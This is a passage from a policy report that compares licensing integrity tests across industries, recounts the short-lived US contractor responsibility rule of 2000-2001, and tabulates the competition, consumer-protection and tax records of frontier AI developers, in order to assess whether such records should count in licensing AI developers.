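Nevada's gambling law gives officials more discretion than any of the rules above. An applicant for a casino licence must prove "good character, honesty and integrity". The Nevada Gaming Commission must also be satisfied that the applicant's prior activities, criminal record, reputation, habits and associations pose no threat to the public interest or to the control of gambling. The statute lists no offences and sets no look-back period, and a rejected applicant cannot ask a court to review the decision. The state legislature explained in the same chapter that gambling is vital to Nevada's economy and that its success depends on public confidence that the games are honest and free of criminals.

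Britain's Gambling Act 2005 is more restrained. The Gambling Commission considers the integrity, competence and financial circumstances of the applicant and of other people relevant to the application. It may, but need not, refuse a licence if any of them has been convicted of an offence listed in the Act. The Act's licensing objectives are to keep crime out of gambling, ensure fair play, and protect children and vulnerable people.

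In nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ask for information about "the character of the applicant" as well as its technical and financial qualifications. The Act does not define character, but the NRC has taken it to mean mainly candour and willingness to follow safety rules, and has looked for a direct connection between past misconduct and the licence at issue. An old tax dispute would be unlikely to count.

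Under a separate provision of the same Act, the NRC may suspend or revoke a licence if a court finds that the licensee violated the antitrust laws in conducting the licensed activity. Congress was worried that a few companies would monopolise a technology that the public had paid to develop. The provision has no real connection with safety, so it is not evidence that companies that fix prices run reactors unsafely.

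American surface coal mining has the most mechanical rule. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a permit applicant must list the notices of violation its mining operations received in the previous three years under that Act and federal air and water laws. If any mine it owns or controls is currently in violation, it cannot get a new permit until it has corrected the problem or is correcting it to the regulator's satisfaction. Federal rules also count unpaid reclamation fees, which are charged on each ton of coal to pay for restoring old mines, so a kind of tax debt can keep a company from getting a new permit.

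The Act goes further with companies whose pattern of wilful violations has caused irreparable damage and indicates an intent not to comply, and denies them any permit. For everyone else, the rule prevents a company from leaving one site ruined and starting to mine another, and it does not require a judgment about the company's character. Because the rule covers every mine the applicant controls, setting up a new subsidiary does little to avoid it.

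### The rules side by side

The table covers what the rules themselves provide. Where a statute does not mention settlements, a regulator with broad discretion may still consider them.

| Regime | Who faces the test | Tax, consumer or competition law named? | Look-back period | Do settlements count? | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British financial firms | The firm and people connected with it | Consumer | None | Not named, but past investigations count | Refusal or loss of permission |
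| British financial managers | The individual | Consumer | None, but age matters | Yes, including civil settlements | Refusal or loss of approval |
| EU banks and investment firms | Board members and key staff | Tax and consumer | No single period, but age and national limits matter | Not named, but regulators' measures and civil lawsuits count | The person cannot take or keep the post |
| US bank acquisitions | Companies, officers, directors and main shareholders | Competition, as an effect of the deal | None | Not mentioned | The Federal Reserve refuses the deal |
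| US broadcasting | The company and its owners and managers | Media-related competition violations; tax crimes count as felonies | Recency matters | Generally not | Refusal or revocation |
| Nevada casinos | The applicant | None | None | Not mentioned | Refusal |
| British gambling | The applicant and relevant people | None in the general criteria | None in the general criteria | Not mentioned | Refusal |
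| US nuclear power | The applicant or licensee | Competition, in the licensed activity | None | The antitrust power needs a court finding | Refusal, suspension or revocation |
| US surface coal mining | The applicant and mines it owns or controls | None | Three years for the list; current violations always count | Notices count without a court ruling | No new permit until the company corrects the violation |

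None of these regimes names all three of tax, consumer and competition violations. But licensing authorities appear to consider more than breaches of their own rules. Even in mining, which comes closest to that narrow approach, violations of air and water law count.

### Which purpose is closest to overseeing AI?

The regimes differ largely because the regulators have different worries. Financial regulators worry that a firm will steal or lose its clients' money, so their lists focus on fraud, insolvency and insider dealing. Nevada's regulators worry that gamblers will stop coming if they think criminals run the casinos. The FCC worries about being lied to, because it cannot watch every station.

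Frontier AI oversight resembles financial oversight in some ways. Developers hold a lot of private data and guard model files that other people would like to steal, so it would make sense to vet the individuals with access to those files, and convictions for theft or fraud would matter. But the worst harms from a frontier model would fall on people who never gave the company money or data, and checking whether the company is honest with its customers does not directly protect them.

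Public confidence is a poor basis for judging AI developers. It allows a regulator to refuse a company that poses no special danger merely because approving it would look bad. This is perhaps acceptable in Nevada, since the state loses little if one unpopular applicant cannot open a casino. The same standard could keep out a careful AI developer with an unpopular owner, and it would give every developer a reason to spend money on its image instead of on safety.

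The FCC's problem is the closest match, because the state laws on frontier AI also depend on what developers report, and an official who receives a false report may have no other way of learning the truth. Nuclear power is a better comparison for the possible harm, but the NRC stations its own inspectors at power plants, and nobody yet does the equivalent at every AI company.

If truthful reporting matters most, tax fraud should count for more than price-fixing, unless the price-fixers also destroyed documents or misled investigators. Lawful tax avoidance should hardly count if the company disclosed it.

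But an AI regulator that copied the FCC's rule exactly would probably disregard a civil finding that Birch kept conversations it had promised to delete, because that is not a felony, an antitrust violation or a false statement to the government. Yet the finding is good evidence of how Birch treats its promises about data, which is much more relevant to AI safety than a station owner's drug conviction is to radio. The FCA accepts a broader range of evidence and could consider it. An AI regulator would do better to take its purpose from the FCC and its rules of evidence from the FCA, though this would make its decisions less predictable.

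The mining rule could work alongside either. A developer that had not complied with a court order or paid a fine would get no permission for its next model until it did. Officials would not have to judge the company's character. But Birch could comply by deleting the old conversations in an afternoon, and it could then proceed even if the executives who broke the promise were still writing its safety reports.

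## What happened when the United States applied such a test to its contractors?

In December 2000 the US government made compliance with tax, consumer-protection and antitrust law part of an integrity test for its contractors, but it revoked the rule a year later. The rule was in force for only about ten weeks, and many agencies exempted themselves for most of that time, so there is hardly any evidence of how officials would have used it. The rule is still relevant because a test for AI developers would face many of the same objections, and because a later study estimated how many companies it would have caught.

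### Why the government wanted a rule

A 1984 law requires federal agencies to buy only from "responsible" sources, which must have, among other things, "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics". The contracting officer, who awards the contract, must reject a company unless the available information clearly shows that it is responsible. For years the main procurement regulation repeated the ethics phrase without explaining it, and officers seldom rejected anyone because of it. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Responsibility, Labor Relations Costs* (2000), gives figures for small businesses. From fiscal year 1996 to 1999, agencies referred only 20 rejections on ethics grounds for review, and the reviewers declined to clear the company in ten of them.

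Meanwhile, companies that had broken the law kept winning contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Contractor Responsibility Regulation*, a history of the dispute, cites two studies by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In 1995 GAO found that 80 firms that had violated the main labour-relations law received more than $23 billion in contracts in one year, about 13 percent of the total. In 1996 it found that 261 contractors cited for workplace-safety violations had received $38 billion. But according to GAO's follow-up study, *Government Contracting* (2002), six firms accounted for almost 90 percent of the $23 billion, and the safety study counted initial charges without reporting how the cases ended.

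In February 1997, Vice President Al Gore promised union leaders that the government would act on contractors' labour-law records. By July 1999, the first draft of the rule also covered tax, environmental, antitrust and consumer-protection law. In support of the rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council), which writes the procurement rules, cited GAO's finding of more than 100 convictions and settlements among the 100 largest defence contractors over four years, with over $400 million in fines and restitution. These cases all concerned procurement law, so they were good evidence that the government kept hiring companies that had cheated it, but weaker evidence that it should also consider how a company treated consumers.

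The FAR Council argued that a company cannot have a satisfactory record of integrity unless it is "essentially, law-abiding", and that law-abiding companies were more likely to do the work properly and on time. The second claim is empirical, but the council offered no real evidence for it. A House committee hearing in October 1999 had already established that the proposal was not based on a study.

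### How the rule worked

Contracting officers had to consider "all relevant credible information" and give the greatest weight to violations adjudicated in the previous three years. One violation would not normally be enough to reject a company, but "repeated, pervasive, or significant" violations might be. Officers also had to consider any agreement a company had made with the government to correct a problem. A company that kept the agreement could still count as responsible, but breaking it was further evidence against the company.

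The rule gave the most weight to convictions and civil judgments for fraud in public contracting, antitrust offences connected with bids, and crimes such as bribery, false statements and tax evasion. Indictments for the same offences came next. Other violations of tax, labour, environmental, antitrust and consumer-protection law ranked lower. Rigging a bid for a government contract therefore counted for more than fixing the price of groceries, and tax evasion counted for more than losing a civil dispute over a tax return.

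Officers would get most of their information from a form. A company bidding for a contract worth more than $100,000 had to tick a box to say whether, in the past three years, any of the following had happened to it under the five areas of law:

- a felony conviction, or an indictment still pending
- a federal court judgment in a civil case that the US government had brought
- an adverse decision by a federal administrative judge, board or commission that found a "willful" violation

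The company had to give details only if the officer asked, and the officer would usually ask only if the company was about to win the contract. Giving a false answer could be a crime.

Officers were supposed to consult their agency's lawyers before rejecting a company on these grounds, and they had to tell the company their reasons. The company could then protest to the agency or to GAO, or go to court. A prompt protest to GAO would usually put the contract on hold while the protest was pending. If the company was a small business, the Small Business Administration could overrule the officer. A rejection applied only to that contract.

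Suppose Birch had bid under this rule within three years after the court found that it had kept customer conversations. If the federal government had brought that case in federal court, Birch would have had to tick "has". If Birch's customers had brought it, Birch could truthfully have ticked "has not", although an officer who happened to read about the case would still have had to consider it. Either way, Birch would not normally have lost the contract over this one violation.

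### The objections

The first draft drew more than 1,500 letters, and the FAR Council later called its two drafts the most controversial it had ever published. Business groups and universities objected, as did two federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the General Services Administration, whose own head sat on the council.

GSA complained that contracting officers "will not have a 'feel' for how serious many of the offenses are". The US Chamber of Commerce counted more than 300 statutes that an officer might have to consider. The council replied that officers could consult lawyers, but a procurement lawyer may know little about pollution or mergers. An AI regulator would probably have the same trouble, because it would hire people who understand model evaluations and computer security but have no particular feel for how serious a tax penalty is.

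Opponents also said the standards were vague. The rule did not say how many violations counted as "repeated" or how serious one had to be to count as "significant", so two officers could read the same record and reach opposite conclusions. If several officers rejected a company over the same facts, they argued, it would be on a hidden blacklist, shut out of government work without the procedure that formal debarment requires. Supporters answered that each decision covered one contract and that the company could challenge it. They also said that officers already had this discretion, and I think the statute's wording supports them.

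 Removing the guidance would leave them with the same power and less idea of how to use it.

Business groups also worried about disputes unrelated to procurement. A union or campaign group with a complaint against a contractor could remind the company that it might lose federal work after an adverse ruling, and the company might then pay to settle a weak case. Contractors would not have had to report settlements on the form, which would have made settling even more attractive. This pressure would be much greater on an AI developer that could lose its licence than on a contractor that could lose one contract.

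### Ten weeks in force

The final rule came out on 20 December 2000, and business groups sued two days later. It took effect on 19 January 2001, the last full day of the Clinton administration. On 31 January Al Matera, who chaired a council of civilian agencies, told the agencies they could suspend the rule for up to six months. Matera had sent GSA's objections to the draft in August and signed the final rule in December.

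The Defense Department, the largest buyer, was outside Matera's council and did not suspend the rule. This may not have made much difference. Government Executive's *Bush administration scraps contractor responsibility rule* reports that in March the Army awarded a $33 million contract to Eagle Global Logistics, which a federal commission had accused of widespread racial and gender discrimination. The Army checked only the list of debarred and suspended companies. The magazine suggests the rule would have required a wider search, but the rule gave little weight to unproven accusations, so Eagle might well have won anyway.

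On 3 April the FAR Council, now under the Bush administration, suspended the rule for everyone. It said officers had not had enough training and companies had not had time to set up systems for tracking their violations. It revoked the rule on 27 December, after receiving 4,698 comments. "We support the objective but find the vehicle unworkable and defective," it wrote in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Responsibility, Labor Relations Costs* (2001). The council preferred to rely on debarment, in which a senior official with specialist staff follows an established procedure to reach a decision that binds every federal agency.

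A year earlier, the council had considered and rejected most of these objections. The main change was the administration, and ten weeks of patchy use had produced little new evidence. The revocation therefore does not show that such a test cannot work, though the lack of training was a real problem that those who wrote the rule should have foreseen.

The old, unexplained phrase about ethics was enough to suspend contractors in a flagrant case. In January 2002 the White House budget director ordered a review of federal contracts with Enron, the collapsed energy company, and Arthur Andersen, its auditor. The General Services Administration suspended both from new contracts in March, the day after prosecutors indicted Andersen for destroying documents.

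### Whom the rule would have caught

Two members of Congress had asked GAO to find out how many contractors had broken the laws the rule covered. GAO took the 16,819 contractors that won new contracts of at least $100,000 in fiscal year 2000 and looked for their names in cases that seven federal agencies had closed in the previous three years. It found 39 with an adjudicated violation, or about one in 430.

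The table shows GAO's results by area of law. It leaves out several hundred cases whose outcome GAO could not determine.

| Area of law | Cases involving contractors | Cases with a violation found | Contractors with a violation found | Contractors that would have had to report one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and employment | 5,168 | 35 | 27 | 1 |
| Environmental | 822 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Antitrust | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
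| Consumer protection | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax (court cases) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another 3,403 contractors, about a fifth of the total, had been involved in cases without an adjudicated violation. Most of the cases that alleged law-breaking ended in a settlement, typically without the contractor admitting wrongdoing. A settlement was not a finding even when a judge approved it, so a record that counts only findings would omit these cases.

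All 13 consumer-protection cases ended this way. The zero in that row therefore reflects how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closes its cases more than how contractors treated their customers. If the FTC had accused Birch of breaking its promise about deleting conversations, Birch could have settled and kept a clean record. But not all 3,403 contractors had necessarily broken the law. Some cases were merger reviews, and others concerned the cost of cleaning up hazardous waste, which a company can owe without having done anything illegal.

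How many contractors would fail a tax test depends even more on what counts as a violation. GAO found no contractor with an adjudicated tax violation, but when it compared taxpayer numbers with the tax authority's records, it found that 7,864 of 13,058 contractors had at least one penalty outstanding. The median total for those contractors was $1,944, though 138 owed more than $1 million each, and a fifth of these were universities or state and local agencies. A tax official told GAO that almost all large corporations violate some tax provision.

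Only 7 of the 39 contractors with adjudicated violations would have had to report them on the form. Some of the others had committed misdemeanours, which the form did not cover. In many more cases, the labour board had found a violation without deciding whether it was "willful", because it did not normally have to. The one antitrust offender, a seller of military insignia, had pleaded guilty to fixing prices and rigging bids, which the older form already covered. The new question would have produced no new reports of tax, consumer or antitrust violations from the companies GAO identified.

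The 39 also varied widely. One was a blood-services organisation that had announced a pay rise the day before a union election. Another was a food company that a court had held liable, along with two others, for thousands of water-pollution violations, at least 15 false monthly reports and the destruction of more than two years of records. A simple count treats these cases alike, but the second should matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a company's safety reports, and the first hardly at all.

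GAO's numbers are rough because it usually had to match companies by name. If one database listed "ABC" and another "A Better Company", the computer missed the match, so GAO probably overlooked some violators. The computer also matched different companies that had the same name. GAO checked 316 matches, not chosen at random, and found that 63 were false. It checked every apparent violator, so the figure of 39 is unlikely to include many wrong companies, but the figure of 3,403 may. GAO also left out state convictions and open cases.

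Contracting officers would have had the same difficulty and less time. Most of the 32 whom GAO asked had no timely access to enforcement databases. Even among the contractors themselves, 18 of the 43 that answered GAO's question said they could not track every type of enforcement action against them. Checking a handful of AI developers would be far easier than checking 16,819 contractors, and a regulator could require each developer to list its subsidiaries, cases and settlements.

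### What survives in procurement law

The government has since restored parts of the test. In 2008 the administration that had revoked the rule added federal tax crimes and unpaid federal taxes to the standards for contractors and the grounds for debarment (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2006-011, Representations and Certifications*, 2008). A later rule in the Federal Register set up a central database on contractors' integrity and performance, after GAO found in 2002 that the government lacked one.

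The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-2 Causes for debarment*, in the version effective from March 2026, lets an official debar a company after a conviction or civil judgment for tax evasion or for antitrust violations "relating to the submission of offers". The official can also debar a company for owing more than $10,000 in delinquent federal taxes. A tax debt does not count as delinquent while the company is still challenging it or paying it in agreed instalments. So a company that loses an honest dispute over an aggressive tax return and then pays cannot be debarred on this ground.

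The list does not include consumer-protection violations or price-fixing outside bids. An official could still use the general grounds, which cover other offences showing a lack of business integrity and any cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects the company's present responsibility. Birch's broken promise might qualify, but the official would have to argue that it does. These grounds are separate from the "supply chain risk" label that the Defense Department tried to apply to Anthropic in 2026.

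Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies can choose whether to debar a contractor, but they may do so only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. Congress has also written exclusions into particular statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, these are often mandatory and are meant as punishment, and the agency that wants to buy generally cannot waive them. The details may change. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reports that the FAR Council is rewriting the whole regulation and published several proposed rules in June 2026.

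European procurement law goes further on tax and competition. The EU's 2014 procurement directive generally requires public buyers to exclude a company if a final, binding decision has established that it failed to pay its taxes. Buyers may also exclude a company for agreements that distort competition or for grave professional misconduct, which could include deceiving consumers. In most cases a company can avoid exclusion by showing that it has corrected the problem, for example by paying compensation and changing its staff and procedures.

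Britain's Procurement Act 2023 makes tax evasion and cartels mandatory grounds for exclusion. But unless the company is on the central debarment list, a public buyer must also consider whether the circumstances behind the offence are continuing or likely to recur. A cartel member that has dismissed the managers responsible and trained their replacements may therefore still win a contract if the buyer believes the company has changed.

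## What are the legal records of the companies building frontier AI?

Google and Meta have the heaviest records among the main developers, mostly under competition and consumer-protection law. OpenAI and Anthropic have no major final finding against them in tax, consumer protection or antitrust. The US tax authority, the IRS, is claiming very large sums from Microsoft and Meta, but no court has found that either company evaded tax. The companies' conduct explains some of these differences, but their age, their size and which country brought the case also explain a good deal.

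The table sorts the main matters by the law involved, so a company that deceived users about their privacy appears under consumer protection. It treats the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, as competition law.

| Company | Matter | Law | Status in December 2026 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | EU, shopping search (2017) | Competition | Final | €2.4bn |
| Google | EU, Android (2018) | Competition | Final since July 2026 | €4.1bn |
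| Google | EU, AdSense (2019) | Competition | Annulled in 2024; Commission appealing | €1.5bn, not owed |
| Google | EU, advertising technology (2025) | Competition | Under appeal | €3.0bn |
| Google | EU, Digital Markets Act (2026) | Competition | Commission decision, July 2026 | €890m |
| Google | US, search | Competition | Violation found in 2024; both sides appealing | No fine |
| Google | US, advertising technology | Competition | Violation found in part in 2025; breakup refused in 2026; Google plans to appeal | No fine |
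| Google | US, Epic Games and the Play store | Competition | Final | No damages |
| Google | US states, Play store | Competition and consumer | Settled; final approval pending in mid-2026 | $700m |
| Google | Sweden, PriceRunner damages | Competition | Under appeal | $2.1bn |
| Google | France, tax-fraud investigation (2019) | Tax | Settled | €965m, including a €500m fine |
| Meta | FTC order (2019) | Consumer | Settled | $5.0bn |
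| Meta | US states, harm to young users | Consumer | Settled in August 2026 | $12.19bn, up to $17.1bn |
| Meta | New Mexico, harm to young users | Consumer | Jury verdict, March 2026 | $375m |
| Meta | FTC, Instagram and WhatsApp | Competition | Meta won in 2025; FTC appealing | None |
| Meta | EU, Facebook Marketplace (2024) | Competition | Under appeal | €798m |
| Meta | EU, Digital Markets Act (2025) | Competition | Under appeal | €200m |
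| Meta | IRS, 2010 tax year | Tax | Court ruled on the valuation in 2025 | Tax due not set by spring 2026 |
| Meta | IRS, 2017 to 2019 | Tax | Pending | $15.89bn claimed |
| Microsoft | US, Windows monopoly (2001) | Competition | Final | No fine |
| Microsoft | EU, Windows (2004), and later non-compliance (2008) | Competition | Final | €497m and €860m |
| Microsoft | EU, broken browser promise (2013) | Competition | Final | €561m |
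| Microsoft | IRS, 2004 to 2013 | Tax | In dispute | $28.9bn claimed |
| Amazon | FTC, Prime subscriptions (2025) | Consumer | Settled | $2.5bn |
| Amazon | FTC and states, online retail | Competition | Pending; trial scheduled for February 2027 | None yet |
| Amazon | EU, Luxembourg tax arrangement | Tax | Amazon won in 2023; final | €250m claimed |
| OpenAI | No major finding | | | |
| Anthropic | No major finding | | | |
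| xAI with SpaceX | EU fine on X (2025) | Consumer and transparency | Under appeal | €120m |
| xAI with SpaceX | FTC, Twitter's use of phone numbers (2022) | Consumer | Settled | $150m |
| Alibaba | China, exclusive deals with merchants (2021) | Competition | Final | 18.2bn yuan, about $2.8bn |
| ByteDance | FTC, children's data (2019) | Consumer | Settled | $5.7m |

### Google

The European Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the accounts of Google's parent company, puts the fine at €2.4 billion. In 2018 the Commission fined Google again, over the terms it imposed on phone makers that used its Android software. Alphabet (2026) reported that the EU's highest court rejected its last appeal in that case in July 2026, and that it then paid $5.2 billion including interest. Waiting for a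 final ruling would have delayed a regulator from counting the Android fine for eight years after the Commission's decision, but counting fines before appeals ended would have included Google's AdSense fine, which the EU's General Court annulled in 2024.

In the United States, the government has won antitrust rulings against Google in two cases, and a California jury found against the company in a third, brought by the game company Epic Games over Google's app store. In August 2024 a judge in Washington ruled against Google over search, where it had paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The judgment restricts how Google distributes its services and requires it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.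 Google argues that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

The government's other case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. In April 2025 a judge in Virginia found that Google's tools for publishers unfairly excluded rivals, but cleared its tools for advertisers and two of its acquisitions. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange. In September 2026 the judge refused to order a sale and required changes to the system instead (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks the changes do very little to Google's monopolies. The Justice Department praised the changes but did not rule out appealing the refusal to order a sale,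 according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Google will probably avoid further penalties after its July 2026 fine under the Digital Markets Act, because EU regulators were pleased with its progress towards compliance, according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026). The amount in the headline is in Singapore dollars.

In March 2023 the judge in the Epic Games case found that Google had failed to preserve employees' internal chats, although it had assured the court that it was taking appropriate steps to keep evidence. For an AI regulator, this is the most worrying episode in all this litigation, though the table doesn't include it. The dispute was about app-store fees, which have little to do with AI safety, but losing evidence after promising a court to keep it is much closer to what a safety regulator would fear.

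### Meta

The FTC's $5 billion penalty settled a claim that Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order by deceiving users about their control over personal data. The 2023 Senate licensing bill was concerned with repeated misconduct of this kind, although Facebook settled both cases without admitting anything. In 2023 the FTC tried to tighten the order again, partly by limiting new product launches. According to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly accounts, that attempt was still stalled in the courts in spring 2026.

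Meta's largest settlement came in August 2026, a week into a trial. The states alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively, had illegally collected data from under-13s and had lied about the dangers. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that 51 attorneys general joined the deal. Meta must set a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 that only a parent can lift, and accept an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day, after raising concerns about Meta's handling of claims that documents were legally privileged.

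Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and owes the rest of the headline $17 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) calls the $17.1 billion deal the largest state consumer-protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s.

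News From The States notes that Meta has not admitted wrongdoing. Since the form used under the American contractor rule of 2000 also did not ask about settlements, Meta could probably have left this one off. A regulator using that form would then have missed the largest consumer settlement in the industry. Google would have had to report the judgment on its default-search deals, because the federal government brought that case and won.

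In New Mexico's separate case against Meta, a jury ordered a $375 million civil penalty in March 2026, and the state said it would seek about $3.7 billion more to repair the harm. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

In Meta's biggest antitrust case, the FTC claimed that the company had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and asked the court to undo the purchases. After a trial, the court ruled for Meta in November 2025, and the FTC appealed in January 2026. Unless the appeal succeeds, a fair test should give this case no weight.

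The tax dispute is about how much Facebook's Irish subsidiary should have paid for technology rights. In 2010 Facebook gave the subsidiary the right to use its platform technology everywhere except the United States and Canada, according to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). The more the technology was worth, the more income Facebook had to report in the United States. The court put the value at $7.79 billion, which Meta says is $1.48 billion more than it had reported, so Facebook's figure was about a fifth too low. The court accepted the IRS's method but said the IRS had used the wrong inputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* (2025).

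Experts can disagree in good faith by that much about the value of a fast-growing company's software. At worst the valuation was aggressive, and nothing in the ruling resembles hidden income. The IRS's later claim for $15.89 billion, plus interest and penalties, rests largely on the same transaction. TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025) says Meta disputes all of it. Olivo's *Meta Can't Force Stipulation Of Facts In $16B Tax Court Fight* (2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing in August 2026 over which facts to agree on.

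### Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies

Microsoft's IRS dispute is also mainly about the prices its subsidiaries charged each other. The IRS proposed the $28.9 billion in 2023 for tax years going back to 2004, and Microsoft contested it through the agency's appeals process.

Microsoft's European record is older but perhaps more relevant to AI. In 2008 the Commission fined the company for failing to comply with a 2004 ruling. In 2013 it fined Microsoft again for breaking a promise to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. Microsoft had left the choice screen out of an update for more than a year, and blamed a technical error. If that is true, the violation is better evidence of incompetence than of dishonesty. Either way, it is not very reassuring, because an AI developer's safety commitments also depend on someone checking that the software does what the company promised.

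Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle allegations that it signed customers up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard for them to cancel. Amazon admitted nothing, but about a week earlier the judge had ruled that it broke a law on online subscriptions by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. A single case can therefore include both a finding and a settlement without admission, so a form that allows only one outcome per case would record it badly.

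China's market regulator fined Alibaba in 2021 for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Alibaba accepted the penalty, which was 4 percent of its domestic sales in 2019. The fine came less than six months after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a public speech. The exclusive deals were real, but foreign officials would have trouble telling how much of the penalty was for the deals and how much was for the speech.

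ByteDance's entry is small because the FTC's 2019 case concerned Musical.ly, an app that ByteDance had bought and merged into TikTok. The case is labelled a consumer case because US law treats breaches of the children's privacy rule as unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024 the Justice Department sued ByteDance and TikTok, alleging that they had kept collecting children's data in breach of the 2019 order.

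### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis. A Rome court has since annulled the fine, which concerned privacy rather than tax, consumer protection or antitrust. In August 2025, xAI, a competitor, and X brought an antitrust suit against OpenAI and Apple.

Almost all of xAI's legal record comes from companies it joined. It merged in 2025 with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The EU fined X partly because its blue check marks misled users about which accounts it had verified. Twitter reached a $150 million settlement with the US government before Elon Musk bought the company. It had asked users for phone numbers to secure their accounts, then used the numbers to target advertising, in breach of a 2011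 FTC order.

Counting that against the engineers who train xAI's models seems harsh, because the owner and most of the staff have changed. Counting the EU fine seems fairer, because Musk controlled X when the conduct occurred and controls xAI now. A rule that counts every violation in the corporate group would treat the two alike.

### Privacy, copyright and safety matters

Several important cases fall outside the three categories.

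- **Privacy.** Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring European users' data to the United States, and Meta paid $725 million to settle a consumer class action over its handling of user data. Google settled privacy claims by Texas for $1.375 billion in 2025. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million the same year, largely over access to European data from China.
- **Copyright.** Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. Music publishers have brought two further suits, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports. The New York Times is suing OpenAI.
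- **Accuracy of information given to regulators.** During the Irish inquiry, TikTok said that it did not store European users' data in China, and later admitted that it had stored some there. Britain's communications regulator fined TikTok £1.875 million in 2024 for supplying inaccurate data about its parental controls.
- **Licensed safety work.** The US Federal Aviation Administration proposed fines of $633,009 against SpaceX in 2024 for allegedly breaking the terms of its launch licences.

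The last two items involve tiny sums for these companies, but they are the most relevant to an AI regulator. SpaceX already does dangerous work under a government licence, so its record of doing that work is more direct evidence than anything in X's advertising business. A regulator that looked only at tax, consumer and antitrust cases would miss that record.

Copyright cases also show that similar conduct can leave companies with different legal records. Authors accused both Anthropic and Meta of taking books from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Meta defeated the claim that training on the books was unlawful, at least against the authors who sued, and is still fighting the claim that it distributed copies while downloading them. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, law professor Deven Desai says "They should've just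 bought them," noting that books cost about $20 each.

Some cases fit more than one category. One ruling against Meta, for example, could be classed as a competition matter, a privacy matter, or both. In November 2025 a Spanish court ordered the company to pay news publishers about €542 million. The court rejected their claim that Meta had abused a dominant position, but held that it had competed unfairly, based on its breach of privacy law. Meta has appealed.

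### Dividing by size and age

The total of the table's last column would be large but nearly meaningless. Roughly half of it would be the two IRS claims, about $45 billion together, although neither is a finding. The total would also include the annulled AdSense fine and count one piece of conduct twice, because PriceRunner's damages are for the same treatment of shopping results that the Commission punished in 2017.

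A better comparison uses only final or settled penalties of at least $1 billion and adjusts them for company size and age. At the end of July 2026, Google had two such penalties, for Android and shopping, worth about $7.9 billion including interest on the Android fine. Meta had one, the FTC's $5 billion penalty, so Google's total was more than 50% higher.

But Google is a bigger company. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $403 billion, and Newsday (2026) gives Meta's as $201 billion. Google's penalties were 2.0 percent of a year's revenue and Meta's were 2.5 percent, so Meta's were larger relative to its size. Google is also older, at 28 years to Meta's 22. For each year in business, Google's penalties come to about 0.07 percent of a year's revenue and Meta's to 0.11 percent, or roughly 60 percent more.

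A month later Meta settled with the states. Counting only the $12.19 billion it definitely owes, its total rose to $17.2 billion, or 8.6 percent of revenue. Its adjusted figure rose to 0.39 percent, more than five times Google's. That one settlement changed the comparison more than both adjustments combined. Each company has so few large cases that I don't put much trust in any ranking built this way.

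A penalty's size relative to revenue also depends on the year chosen. The FTC's penalty was about 7 percent of Facebook's revenue in 2019, when the company agreed to pay it, and is a much smaller share of Meta's revenue now only because Meta has grown.

There is still good reason to adjust for company size. A company with billions of users has more people to mislead and more rivals to exclude, and authorities prefer cases that affect many people. EU competition fines also depend on a company's sales, so a large company pays more than a small one for the same conduct.

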